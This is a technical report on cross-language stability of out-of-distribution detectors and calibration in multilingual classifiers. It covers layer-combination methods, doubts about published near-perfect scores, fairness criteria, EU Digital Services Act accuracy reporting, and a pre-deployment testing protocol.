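The table shows average AUROC by language. The last-layer results are averages over training sets, as in the earlier comparison of languages.

| Score | How the layers are combined | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | not combined | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis | last layer only | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
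| Mahalanobis | plain average | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | isolation forest | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cosine | last layer only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Cosine | plain average | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cosine | isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Cosine | cosine | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

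Using all the layers doesn't guarantee steadier detection across languages. When a second Mahalanobis distance combines the distances from each layer, English is 0.28 ahead of Spanish, almost as large a gap as the one between English and German with the energy score.

Averaging Mahalanobis distances across layers works worse than using the last layer alone in every language, whereas averaging cosine scores works better. This is probably because Mahalanobis distances can be much larger at some layers than at others, so a few layers dominate the average. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, which limits this effect. An isolation forest avoids the problem because it splits each layer's scores within that layer's own range.

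The isolation forest over Mahalanobis distances improves on the last layer alone in all four languages, but its false-alarm rate still differs widely between them. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD texts, the detector flags 16% of in-distribution texts in English, 24% in German, 35% in French and 45% in Spanish.

### Results on the same training sets

The best evidence that the isolation forest makes detection steadier across languages comes from training sets that exist in several languages. This table gives the forest's AUROC when it uses Mahalanobis distances, with the last-layer result in brackets.

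| Training set | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 0.95 (0.90) | 0.96 (0.85) | 0.95 (0.74) |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.67 (0.63) | 0.69 (0.70) | 0.66 (0.61) |
| Swiss court judgments | 0.93 (0.82) | not included | 1.00 (0.99) |
| X-stance | 0.92 (0.82) | not included | 0.99 (0.93) |

Reading all layers narrows the gap between the best and worst language on every training set. The gap falls from 0.16 to 0.01 on PAWS-X and from 0.09 to 0.03 on tweets. This improvement doesn't show in the language averages because the last layer's weak results fall on different datasets in different languages and partly cancel out.

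Some of the improvement may only reflect the upper limit of AUROC, since scores close to 1 can't differ much. The OOD datasets still differ between languages. On tweets, scores are nearly equal across the three languages, but all are poor and far from the limit. Adding the other layers hardly helps there, so the type of text still matters much more than the language.

### Are the near-perfect results real?

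The combination of cosine scores by cosine similarity has an AUROC of 1.00 ± 0.00 and a false positive rate of 0.00 in French, Spanish and German. The AUROC averages cover 66 pairs of datasets, including Spanish tweets tested against other Spanish tweets. Darrin and colleagues recommend a similar method that combines the cosine scores by depth and has an average AUROC of 0.99 over the whole benchmark.

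Another of their experiments casts doubt on these figures. They repeated the tests with a single second detector for all classes, instead of one per class. With cosine similarity, this change should make no difference. The original version finds the most similar stored profile in each class and then takes the best match over the classes, which is simply the most similar stored profile overall:

$$\min_c \Big(-\max_{i \in c} \cos(p, p_i)\Big) = -\max_i \cos(p, p_i)$$

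Here $p$ is the new text's profile and the $p_i$ are the stored profiles. By the paper's definitions, cosine scores don't depend on the class either, so each text has only one profile. The two versions should therefore give identical results, but their reported averages are 0.98 and 0.51. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a method the paper doesn't describe.

The English results are also odd. The mean AUROC is 0.98 ± 0.10 and the mean false positive rate is 0.04 ± 0.20, which is what a detector would get if it were perfect in 96% of the tests and gave every text the same score in the other 4%. The two pairs that compare TREC with itself could account for nearly half of the failures. But detectors usually have many results between perfect and useless, and there seem to be almost none here.

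The way the method computes the stored profiles may introduce error. The published formula scores each training text against the whole training set, including the text itself. With cosine similarity, each text would then be its own best match, with a similarity of 1, so all the stored profiles would be the same list of −1s. This would affect the second detectors in different ways.

| Second detector for cosine scores | What the formula implies | Published average AUROC |
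|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Same score for every new text, so 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Depth | Same score for every new text, so 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Local outlier factor | Almost the same ranking as a plain average, which has 0.93 | 0.93 |

An isolation forest can't split identical profiles. They also all lie on the same side of any new profile, so the new profile's depth is always zero. Only the local outlier factor result fits the formula. The experiments with the other two detectors must have differed from the formula, perhaps by leaving each training text out of its own comparison. The paper doesn't mention such a step or a held-out set, and it doesn't link to the code.

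Self-comparison alone therefore doesn't explain the near-perfect results, but it would cause serious problems when the detector is deployed. Darrin and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of training texts. If every training text matches itself perfectly, almost any new text will look more unusual than all of them and be flagged. AUROC wouldn't reveal this. A developer can avoid the problem by computing the stored profiles from one set of held-out in-distribution texts and the threshold from another.

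The isolation forest over cosine scores also has suspicious results. With classifiers trained on tweet sentiment, its AUROC is 1.00 in French and Spanish and 0.99 in German, while no other published method using cosine scores exceeds 0.76 on these sets. On PAWS-X, the isolation forest scores 0.84 to 0.88, while a plain average of the cosine scores reaches 0.97 to 0.99. It is hard to see why the isolation forest would be nearly perfect on the hardest data but worse than a plain average on easier data.

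The results for the isolation forest over Mahalanobis distances are more believable, since the results by training set match the language averages in French, Spanish and German. But they have the same contradiction as the last-layer results, because the German average is 0.52 instead of 0.90 when grouped by OOD dataset. The paper doesn't break down the near-perfect combinations by dataset for any of the four languages, so they can't be checked this way. A replication would need to publish the results for every pair and keep the texts used for fitting separate from those used for testing.

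### Calibration before the last layer in language models

*Beyond the Final Layer* tests whether the earlier layers of large language models give better confidence scores for multiple-choice questions. A language model normally applies an output matrix $W$ to its last vector to get a probability for each possible next word or word piece. The researchers applied the same matrix to the vector $h_\ell$ at every layer and recorded the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ that the model finally chose:

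$$\text{conf}_\ell = \big[\text{softmax}(W h_\ell)\big]_{\hat{y}}$$

In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, starting at layer 24 of 32 for LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 for Aya. The researchers found the same pattern in all eight model families they tested and in a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They think training mostly on English adapts the last layer to English output and makes its confidence less reliable in other languages.

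A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that average confidence happens to match accuracy at an intermediate layer. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time, and its average confidence rises from 30% at layer 20 to 45% at layer 25 and 70% at the last layer. Layer 25 will probably have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This explanation could apply to Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but not to LLaMA3, which was underconfident outside English.

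The researchers also propose choosing layers separately for each language. Their method averages the probabilities from every layer that is better calibrated than the final layer, then applies a correction such as temperature scaling. They call it training-free, but a developer needs labelled examples in each language to measure how well each layer is calibrated. The method has much less room to improve Qwen3 than LLaMA3, because Qwen3's ECE was only 1.6 points higher in other languages than in English.

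### A correctness probe trained on French

The classifier that Kyriakou and colleagues trained on French questions, usually called a probe, also reads every layer of a language model. It computes a weighted average of the layers' vectors and uses it to predict whether the model's answer is right:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(v \cdot \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

Training sets $v$, $b$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which add up to one. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The table compares the French probe with probes trained on the target language and with sequence likelihood, the model's length-adjusted probability for its own answer. The AUROC values are for Qwen3 8B on the open-ended questions of MKQA.

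| Language | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on the target language | Sequence likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the probe gets worse as languages become less similar to French. The large drop in Japanese fits this, but Russian did better than English, which shares French's alphabet and had an AUROC of 0.70. On their other set of questions, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five new languages, so similarity to French made little difference there.

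The Japanese model vectors contain information about correctness, because a probe trained on Japanese had the highest AUROC in the table, but the French probe couldn't use most of it. Sequence likelihood, which needs no training and uses only the model's output, was steadier across these three languages. But its calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 56 to 62 points compared with 16 to 20 for the French probe.

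Removing the middle layers generally hurt the probe most, while removing some later ones occasionally helped. However, a probe that weighted every layer equally did about as well as one that learned the weights. In these models, each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information from the middle layers can persist to the end. A developer may therefore be able to read all the layers without working out which ones matter.

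### Would this work for a multilingual encoder?

The findings on language models make it more plausible that the earlier layers of mBERT or XLM-R contain useful information in many languages. But a developer can't copy the calibration method directly. The classification layer of a fine-tuned encoder was trained only on the last layer's vectors, so each earlier layer would need its own classification layer. A correctness probe would be easier to adapt, but it would predict errors rather than detect unfamiliar content, and training it would require labelled texts on which the classifier makes some mistakes.

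MILTOOD-C includes encoders, but it doesn't test whether a detector transfers between languages. Darrin and colleagues fitted each detector on training texts in the same language as the test texts. If a detector were fitted only on English, texts in another language would have a language-specific offset at every layer. Even if each offset were small, a second detector applied to the twelve layer distances could flag valid texts in the new language because all twelve distances were slightly high at once.

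Centring could reduce this problem if the developer subtracted a separate average for each layer and language. The same hundred or so unlabelled texts would provide the averages for all the layers. A good place to start would be layers 6 to 11 of XLM-R, where Chang and colleagues found that languages look similar after centring.

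## What should stability across languages mean?

The most useful definition of stability is probably that a detector meets a minimum standard in every language it serves, at the threshold the operator uses. A small difference between languages isn't enough, because a detector can perform equally badly in all of them. Some other reasonable requirements conflict with each other. For example, if a classifier is more accurate in one language than in another, it can't be calibrated in both and also have the same average confidence in both languages when it's right, and the same in both when it's wrong. EU law requires the largest online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

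### Five possible requirements

Let $A_\ell$ be a detector's AUROC in language $\ell$. At the operator's threshold, let $F_\ell$ be the false alarm rate, $M_\ell$ the miss rate (the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts) and $C_\ell$ the coverage. Some systems also output a probability $q$ that a text is OOD.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Small spread | $\max_\ell A_\ell - \min_\ell A_\ell \le \varepsilon$ |
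| Floor for the worst language | $\min_\ell A_\ell \ge r$ |
| Equal error rates | $F_\ell = F$ and $M_\ell = M$ for every $\ell$ |
| Calibration in every language | $P(\text{OOD} \mid q = v,\ \ell) = v$ for every $v$ and $\ell$ |
| Similar coverage | $\max_\ell C_\ell - \min_\ell C_\ell \le \varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the operator tolerates and $r$ is the lowest acceptable AUROC. The first two requirements don't depend on the threshold, so a detector can meet both and still raise far more false alarms in one language than in another. An operator can also set a floor on other measures, for instance by requiring a detector to catch at least half of the OOD texts in every language.

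### Comparing three detectors

Suppose an operator has to choose between three detectors for a service in three languages.

| Detector | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Average | Lowest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

A has the best average, and B has the best worst-language result. C varies least across languages, but it is worse than A and B in every one.

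AUROC makes B look better than it would be in use. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and the operator sets a separate threshold in each language to give a 5% false-alarm rate. The detectors would then miss the following shares of OOD texts.

| Detector | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 43% | 82% |
| B | 64% | 66% | 68% |
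| C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

B is steady, but it misses about two thirds of the OOD texts in every language. If the operator required a detector to catch at least half of those texts, A would pass in the first two languages and B would fail in all three.

If the system can identify the language of a text, the operator can use different detectors for different languages. Using A for the first two languages and B for the third gives AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Compared with using B alone, two languages improve a lot and the third stays the same, but the spread grows from 0.02 to 0.15. A large spread is a good reason to investigate, but a small spread is a poor target because a limit on it would rule out changes like this one, which harms nobody.

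Requiring equal error rates has a similar weakness. With A, the operator can set thresholds that equalise the false alarm rates, but the miss rates will then differ. To equalise both, the operator would have to make the detector worse in the first two languages, for example by ignoring some of its flags at random, which wouldn't help anyone who writes in the third. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) argue in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* that requiring equal accuracy can likewise lead developers to choose a worse model overall when languages have unequal training data.

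### When calibration and equal confidence conflict

A minimum AUROC is compatible with calibration, because a developer can usually recalibrate the scores in one language without changing their order. Calibration is harder to combine with equal treatment of right and wrong answers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for any two groups and any method of assigning probabilities. They were writing about decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis, but the result also applies to languages. They considered three conditions:

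1. The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
2. Cases that have the property in question get the same average score in both groups.
3. Cases that lack it get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the property is equally common in both groups or the predictions are perfect.

A short calculation shows why. Let the property be that the classifier's answer is right, and let $p$ be its accuracy in a language. Right answers have an average confidence of $x$ and wrong answers an average of $y$. Calibration makes average confidence equal to accuracy, so

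$$p\,x + (1 - p)\,y = p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{y}{1 - x} = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in two languages, the left side of the second equation is too, so the accuracies must be equal. The only exception is a perfect classifier, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

Suppose a calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time in English, with an average confidence of 0.93 on its right answers and 0.63 on its wrong ones. In another language it is right 75% of the time. If its wrong answers there also average 0.63, its right answers can average only 0.79. To keep its right answers at 0.93, it would have to lower the average for wrong answers to 0.21, which would require separating right answers from wrong ones much better than it does in English.

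This helps explain why the commercial decision models accepted fewer correct answers outside English. Even when confidence is well calibrated, more correct answers will usually fall below a fixed threshold of 0.9 in a language where the model is less accurate. The theorem doesn't show how large the gap has to be, so some of the measured differences may be larger than calibration requires.

Calibrating each language separately doesn't avoid the conflict. In the proof, the method uses only a description of each case, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that this description may reveal the group, as the words of a text reveal its language. They also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only if the two groups have nearly equal shares or the predictions are nearly perfect.

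For an OOD detector, the property is whether an input is OOD. The theorem applies only if the detector outputs probabilities, so it doesn't restrict a raw Mahalanobis distance or energy score.

### Equal error rates can mean unequal coverage

The theorem concerns average scores. At a single threshold, equal error rates conflict with equal coverage and with equal precision. If $\pi_\ell$ is the share of texts in language $\ell$ that are OOD, then

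$$C_\ell = 1 - \pi_\ell\,(1 - M_\ell) - (1 - \pi_\ell)\,F_\ell$$

Suppose a bank launches a product only in Germany, and its classifier has no class for questions about the product. As a result, 10% of German messages are OOD, compared with 1% of French ones. The detector has a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate in both languages.

| Per 1,000 messages | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| OOD messages flagged | 80 | 8 |
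| Ordinary messages flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 94.3% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 64% | 14% |

The detector flags ordinary messages at almost the same rate in both languages, but it flags more than twice as many German messages overall. The bank would have to flag at least 115 ordinary French messages per 1,000 to lower French coverage to the German level, or let through at least 42 of the 100 German OOD messages to raise German coverage to the French level.

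Equal coverage of all messages therefore makes little sense when the messages differ between languages. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about statistical parity, the requirement that two groups get the same average score overall. The law sometimes requires it, they note, but it is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment. If the aim is to avoid refusing ordinary users more often in one language, the operator should compare coverage of in-distribution texts, which is one minus the false alarm rate. For an error warning, the equivalent is coverage of correct answers.

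Low precision in French is also a problem because staff who find that six out of seven flags are false alarms may stop checking them carefully. Raising the French threshold would improve precision but would let more OOD messages through.

### Should every user count equally?

One way to choose is to maximise the average, weighted by each language's share of users $w_\ell$:

$$\max_d \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell(d)$$

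where $d$ stands for a detector. The argument for this is that a missed OOD text does the same damage in any language, so the operator should prevent as many as possible. Suppose 70% of users write in language 1, 25% in language 2 and 5% in language 3, and OOD texts are equally common in each. At 5% false alarms, A would miss about 32% of all OOD texts and B about 64%. Choosing B to protect the smallest group would double the total number of misses.

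The weakness of weighting by user numbers is that a small group hardly affects the average. Raising A's AUROC in language 3 from 0.70 to 0.80 would increase the weighted average by only 0.005, so a developer judged on that average has little reason to make the improvement. The language may also have few users because the service works badly in it, and then the weights would help preserve the problem.

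Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers usually rank multilingual models by a simple average over languages, without giving a reason. They found no study that used a weighted average, presumably because the weights are hard to justify. A simple average also favors some users, since it gives each speaker of a small language more weight than each speaker of a large one. The mix of users can also change after deployment. In the three-detector example, if languages 1 and 2 have equal numbers of users, A has the better average until language 3 reaches about 52% of users.

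### Protecting the worst-off language

Choudhury and Deshpande recommend considering the model whose lowest result in any language is highest:

$$\max_d \min_\ell A_\ell(d)$$

They base this on the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society. They argue that it fits the purpose of multilingual models, which is largely to serve languages with little labelled data. They also argue, without appealing to fairness, that maximising the lowest result is the safest choice for the average when an operator doesn't know the future mix of users. The worst case for any detector is that everyone writes in its weakest language. With B, the average can't fall below 0.80 whatever the mix, while with A it could fall to 0.70.

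Choudhury and Deshpande reviewed published results for four encoders on XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests. XLM-R had the highest average score across languages on all nine tasks. On three of them, however, MMTE, an encoder from a translation model, had the highest minimum score across languages.

| Task | XLM-R, average / lowest | MMTE, average / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 / 15.9 | 72.3 / 43.1 |
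| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 / 31.9 | 58.1 / 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 / 1.3 | 58.3 / 3.9 |

The lowest score across languages is not enough to tell whether an improvement is worthwhile. On parts of speech, choosing MMTE lowers the average score by 0.3 points and raises the score in the worst language by 27 points, which is easy to defend. On names, it lowers the average by 7 points and raises the lowest score from 1.3 to 3.9, a level at which neither encoder is usable.

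The minimum also depends on a single test set. If poor translation makes the labels in one language wrong, those errors may determine which detector the operator buys. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore advise researchers to examine unusually high and low results first and to exclude a language if its test set is unreliable. To break ties, they suggest comparing the second-lowest results, then the third-lowest, and so on. They also ask researchers to state which principle they used to choose a model.

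Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, built such principles into meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new language from a few examples. Meta-learning usually minimises the average loss over the training languages. They compared this with minimising the largest loss, and with minimising the average while keeping every language's loss below a ceiling $r$.

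Ponti and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech and tested it on 14 languages with few or no relatives in the data. The table gives F1 with no examples of the test language and with 20. $L_\ell$ is the loss in language $\ell$. The last two rows use an optimiser they designed for these aims.

| Training aim | Average, no examples | Worst language, no examples | Average, 20 examples | Worst language, 20 examples |
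|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of $L_\ell$ | 51.5 | 24.1 | 69.5 | 44.9 |
| Lowest $\max_\ell L_\ell$ | 52.5 | 16.4 | 70.3 | 45.2 |
| Lowest average with $L_\ell \le r$ | 53.1 | 22.6 | 70.0 | 48.1 |

Both alternatives slightly raised the average. With 20 examples, the ceiling also raised the score in the worst language by about 3 points, but without examples, minimising the largest loss lowered that score by nearly 8 points. This can happen because training targets only the worst of the training languages, and the worst test language may have little in common with any of them. Results on question answering were also mixed. After 20 examples, the share of exactly correct answers in the worst language was 48.2% with the usual aim, 47.1% with the largest loss and 48.9% with the ceiling. Ordinary training on all the languages together reached 49.5%.

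These experiments measured F1 and correct answers, so they don't show whether similar training would make a detector more stable. But the ceiling is a good model for choosing a detector. An operator can set a floor, discard every detector that falls below it in any language, and take the one with the best average among the rest. This rule selects A with a floor of 0.65, selects B with a floor of 0.75, and rejects all three with a floor of 0.85. The floor should reflect how much harm a missed text or a false alarm does.

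A classifier can meet a minimum standard for a language on average and still fall below it for some of that language's speakers. In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (2022), Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard tested three multilingual models, including mBERT and XLM-R, on parallel fill-in-the-blank sentences in four languages, and recorded the participants' gender and native language. The models performed about equally well across groups in Spanish, but their performance differed greatly between groups in German.

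### Supporting only validated languages

The third position is to use a detector only in languages where tests show that it works, and to tell users which languages those are. In the example, the operator would run A in languages 1 and 2 and send messages in language 3 to staff. Like flagging every untested language, this makes the most sense when errors are serious. It also avoids implying that a model works in every language that appears in its pre-training data. Choudhury and Deshpande cite a study that found that using mBERT gave worse results than using no pre-trained model for the 30% of its languages with the least pre-training text.

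The main objection is that leaving out a language improves every measure in the table of requirements. Without language 3, detector A's lowest AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and its spread falls from 0.25 to 0.05, although the detector hasn't changed. To prevent this, an operator should report excluded languages as having no automated coverage and publish how long their speakers wait for an answer.

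Some operators also can't refuse text in languages that their classifiers handle badly. A bank can refer such a message to staff, but a social network already hosts posts in those languages. If it doesn't moderate them automatically, it needs enough moderators who can read them, or harmful posts will stay up.

The second and third positions combine well for a system that can refer messages to people. The operator sets a minimum standard, automates decisions only in languages that meet it, and treats the others as unfinished work.

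### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers of online services, except most small firms, to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools (Article 15(1)(e)). Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (Article 42(2)(c)).

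The law doesn't define accuracy, an omission that Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) criticised soon after the EU adopted the law. They pointed out that the share of correct predictions is an unsuitable measure when harmful posts are rare, and that the law doesn't specify which data or whose judgments to measure accuracy against.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addressed part of the problem by requiring platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall (here, the share of violating content that the system catches) in a standard template and describe how they calculated them. The template also has a rule for mixed languages. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the audio, English if it is in the text, and both if it is equally in both.

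These duties only require reporting, so a platform with a recall of 0.90 in English and 0.30 in Maltese would comply as long as it published both figures. The template also covers only the EU's 24 official languages, which leaves out others that many residents use, such as Arabic and Ukrainian.

### What the platforms reported

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large social networks. Only four gave the figures by language, and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. Three gave them by country, which is a poor substitute because Belgian figures, for example, would mix Dutch, French and German, while German-language posts would be split between several countries. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally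 track the language of content.

Trujillo and colleagues list the overall figures for each platform. The last column below is a calculation from those figures. If $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and all three measures come from the same content, the share of that content that breaks the rules is

$$\pi = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{1 - 2R + R/P}$$

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
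|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 2% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| X | 7 languages | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | by country | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | by country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |
| YouTube, user content | by country | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
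| Pinterest | none | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |

(The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it later describes as reporting by country.)

YouTube's figures show why Wei and colleagues objected to plain accuracy. The system had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.0015, so it caught only about one in 670 violations. If only 1.1% of the content broke the rules, a system that never flagged anything would be about as accurate.

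The platforms also seem to have measured different things. TikTok's figures imply that nearly all the content it tested broke the rules, perhaps because it mostly checked posts its system had already removed. The regulation may have encouraged this, since it specifies accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because it depends on the violations the system missed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of content, although averaging over several classifiers could produce them.

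The figures therefore can't show which platform moderates best, and differences between languages could be just as misleading. If violations are more common in one language, precision will be higher there even when the error rates are equal, as in the bank example. But if a platform measured all three indicators on a random sample of posts in each language, outsiders could calculate its false alarm and miss rates and compare those rates instead.

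A second round of reports followed in August 2026. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to new reports from LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and YouTube, among others.

### Multilingual tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have also started to compare languages, though they test large AI models rather than moderation systems. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says its purpose was to improve testing methods and find out whether results change with the language. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise as a test of how well models follow safety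 rules in different languages, and names Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea among the other participants.

The institutes tested ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The tests covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) explains in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* that developers train and test models mainly in English, which may leave gaps in the safeguards for other languages. Only two of the ten languages, English and French, are among the 24 for which platforms must report under the Digital Services Act.

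## How can stability be tested before deployment?

A team can test stability by running the same classifier and detector on the same messages in every language, at a threshold it chose beforehand. With 500 in-distribution messages per language, it can measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within about 2 points. Even if a detector worked equally well in 14 languages, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 3 points by chance. The team also has to train the classifier several times, because runs that perform similarly in English can differ widely in other languages. In one experiment, ten runs were within 1 point of each other in English but up to 15 points apart in French.

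### The protocol

1. Write down the languages, the requirement and the rule for setting the threshold. The requirement could be that in every language the detector flags at most 10% of in-distribution messages and catches at least half of the OOD ones.
2. Collect about 500 in-distribution and 500 OOD messages, and have people translate them into every language.
3. Collect a second set of messages that native speakers wrote in each language.
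4. Fine-tune the same encoder on the same task at least five times with different random seeds, and refit the detector each time.
5. Choose the model version and the threshold on separate development data.
6. Run the test once, and report false alarm and miss rates for each language with confidence intervals.
7. Check whether the gap between languages is larger than chance would produce.

The closest published example is the confidence-threshold study by Yao and colleagues, although it didn't test out-of-distribution detection. They wrote their analysis plan before sending the first request, excluded every item they had used in earlier experiments, and didn't look at the results until they had sent every request.

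Their earlier, exploratory experiment shows why the threshold should be fixed in advance. At a threshold of 0.7, gpt-6-luna's coverage was detectably lower in 9 languages than in English, and at 0.95 it was detectably lower in 35. A team that chose the threshold after seeing such results could make the same model look fairly stable or very unstable.

### Where to get parallel items

Parallel items avoid the main weakness of MILTOOD-C, which uses different datasets in different languages. *XNLI* (2018) translates its sentence pairs for a similar reason, to keep the data as close as possible across languages.

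The OOD messages also have to be parallel. One easy way to get them is to leave some classes out of training. For example, a team could train on most of the intents in MASSIVE's voice-assistant requests and use requests for the remaining intents as OOD messages. These requests would also be close to the system's scope, as many real OOD messages are.

A team that needs to translate its own test items can estimate the cost from *MULTI3NLU++* (Moghe, Razumovskaia and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of banking and hotel queries. Professionals translated 3,080 real customer queries into Spanish, Marathi, Turkish and Amharic over five months for £7,624. That is about £0.62 per query per language, so 1,000 items would cost roughly £620 per language. The translators first translated 50 sentences per domain, which native speakers checked for natural, colloquial wording.

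The team could also use this dataset to test OOD detection by training a classifier on banking queries and treating hotel queries as the OOD texts. The two domains share 25 of their 62 intents, so the OOD texts should include only hotel queries with hotel-specific intents.

### Translation can create a gap

Translation can change the clues that a classifier relies on. Classifiers trained on English sentence pairs tend to predict that one sentence follows from the other when the two share many words. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so a word that appeared in both English sentences might not appear in both translations.

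Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found this effect in XLM-R. The correct answer is "follows" for a third of the items, and XLM-R gave that answer for 32% of the English items but only 27% of the translated ones.

They then fine-tuned XLM-R on English texts machine-translated into Finnish and back. The gap between English and the average of the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 to 6.8 points. On 2,490 pairs they collected directly in Spanish, the change made no clear difference (81.0% before, 80.8% after). Part of the original gap therefore came from the difference between original and translated text rather than between languages.

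The effect was weaker in question answering, where translators had seen the question and its context together. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing original items in every language, translating from a language other than English, or translating whole documents. A team that translates customer messages can at least show translators the full conversation.

Outright translation errors matter too. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that an Icelandic version of a science test translates "bi-flagellate" as "tvíflagella", which isn't an Icelandic word. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) associates translation errors with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. The errors affected scores more than the ranking of models, which is a serious problem for a stability test because a limit such as 10% false alarms applies to the rate itself.

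### Why native messages are needed as well

Even a faithful translation covers only the topics in the original test. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 language models on a machine-translated exam benchmark and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings agreed at up to 0.89 for tests based on a school curriculum (about 95% of model pairs in the same order), but only at 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden (about 75%). The test about Sweden was the only one without answer options, which may explain part of the difference.

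*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that results on a native Chinese benchmark correlated at 0.68 with human judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated benchmarks.

These studies tested language models, but the problem is probably similar for a customer-service classifier. Translated English messages won't mention a local payment service or use the slang of customers in another country. Translating with a language model doesn't help, because its translations can make a test too easy, as the study of 25 decision models found.

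Whether a language passes should depend on results from the native set, because it is closer to what the system will receive. Differences between languages on that set could still come from the topics people write about, and the parallel set helps the team check this.

### Runs that agree in English can differ elsewhere

In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT ten times on English documents from MLDoc, a topic classification dataset, changing only the random seed. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on English development data. These accuracies were all between 96.8% and 97.7%.

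They also tested whether development accuracy predicts accuracy in another language. For random pairs of saved versions, they checked how often the one with higher development accuracy was also better in the target language, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

| Language | Lowest accuracy in ten runs | Highest | English data picks the better version | Target-language data does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
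| Spanish | 77.7% | 82.3% | 59% | 92% |
| French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 57% | 97% |
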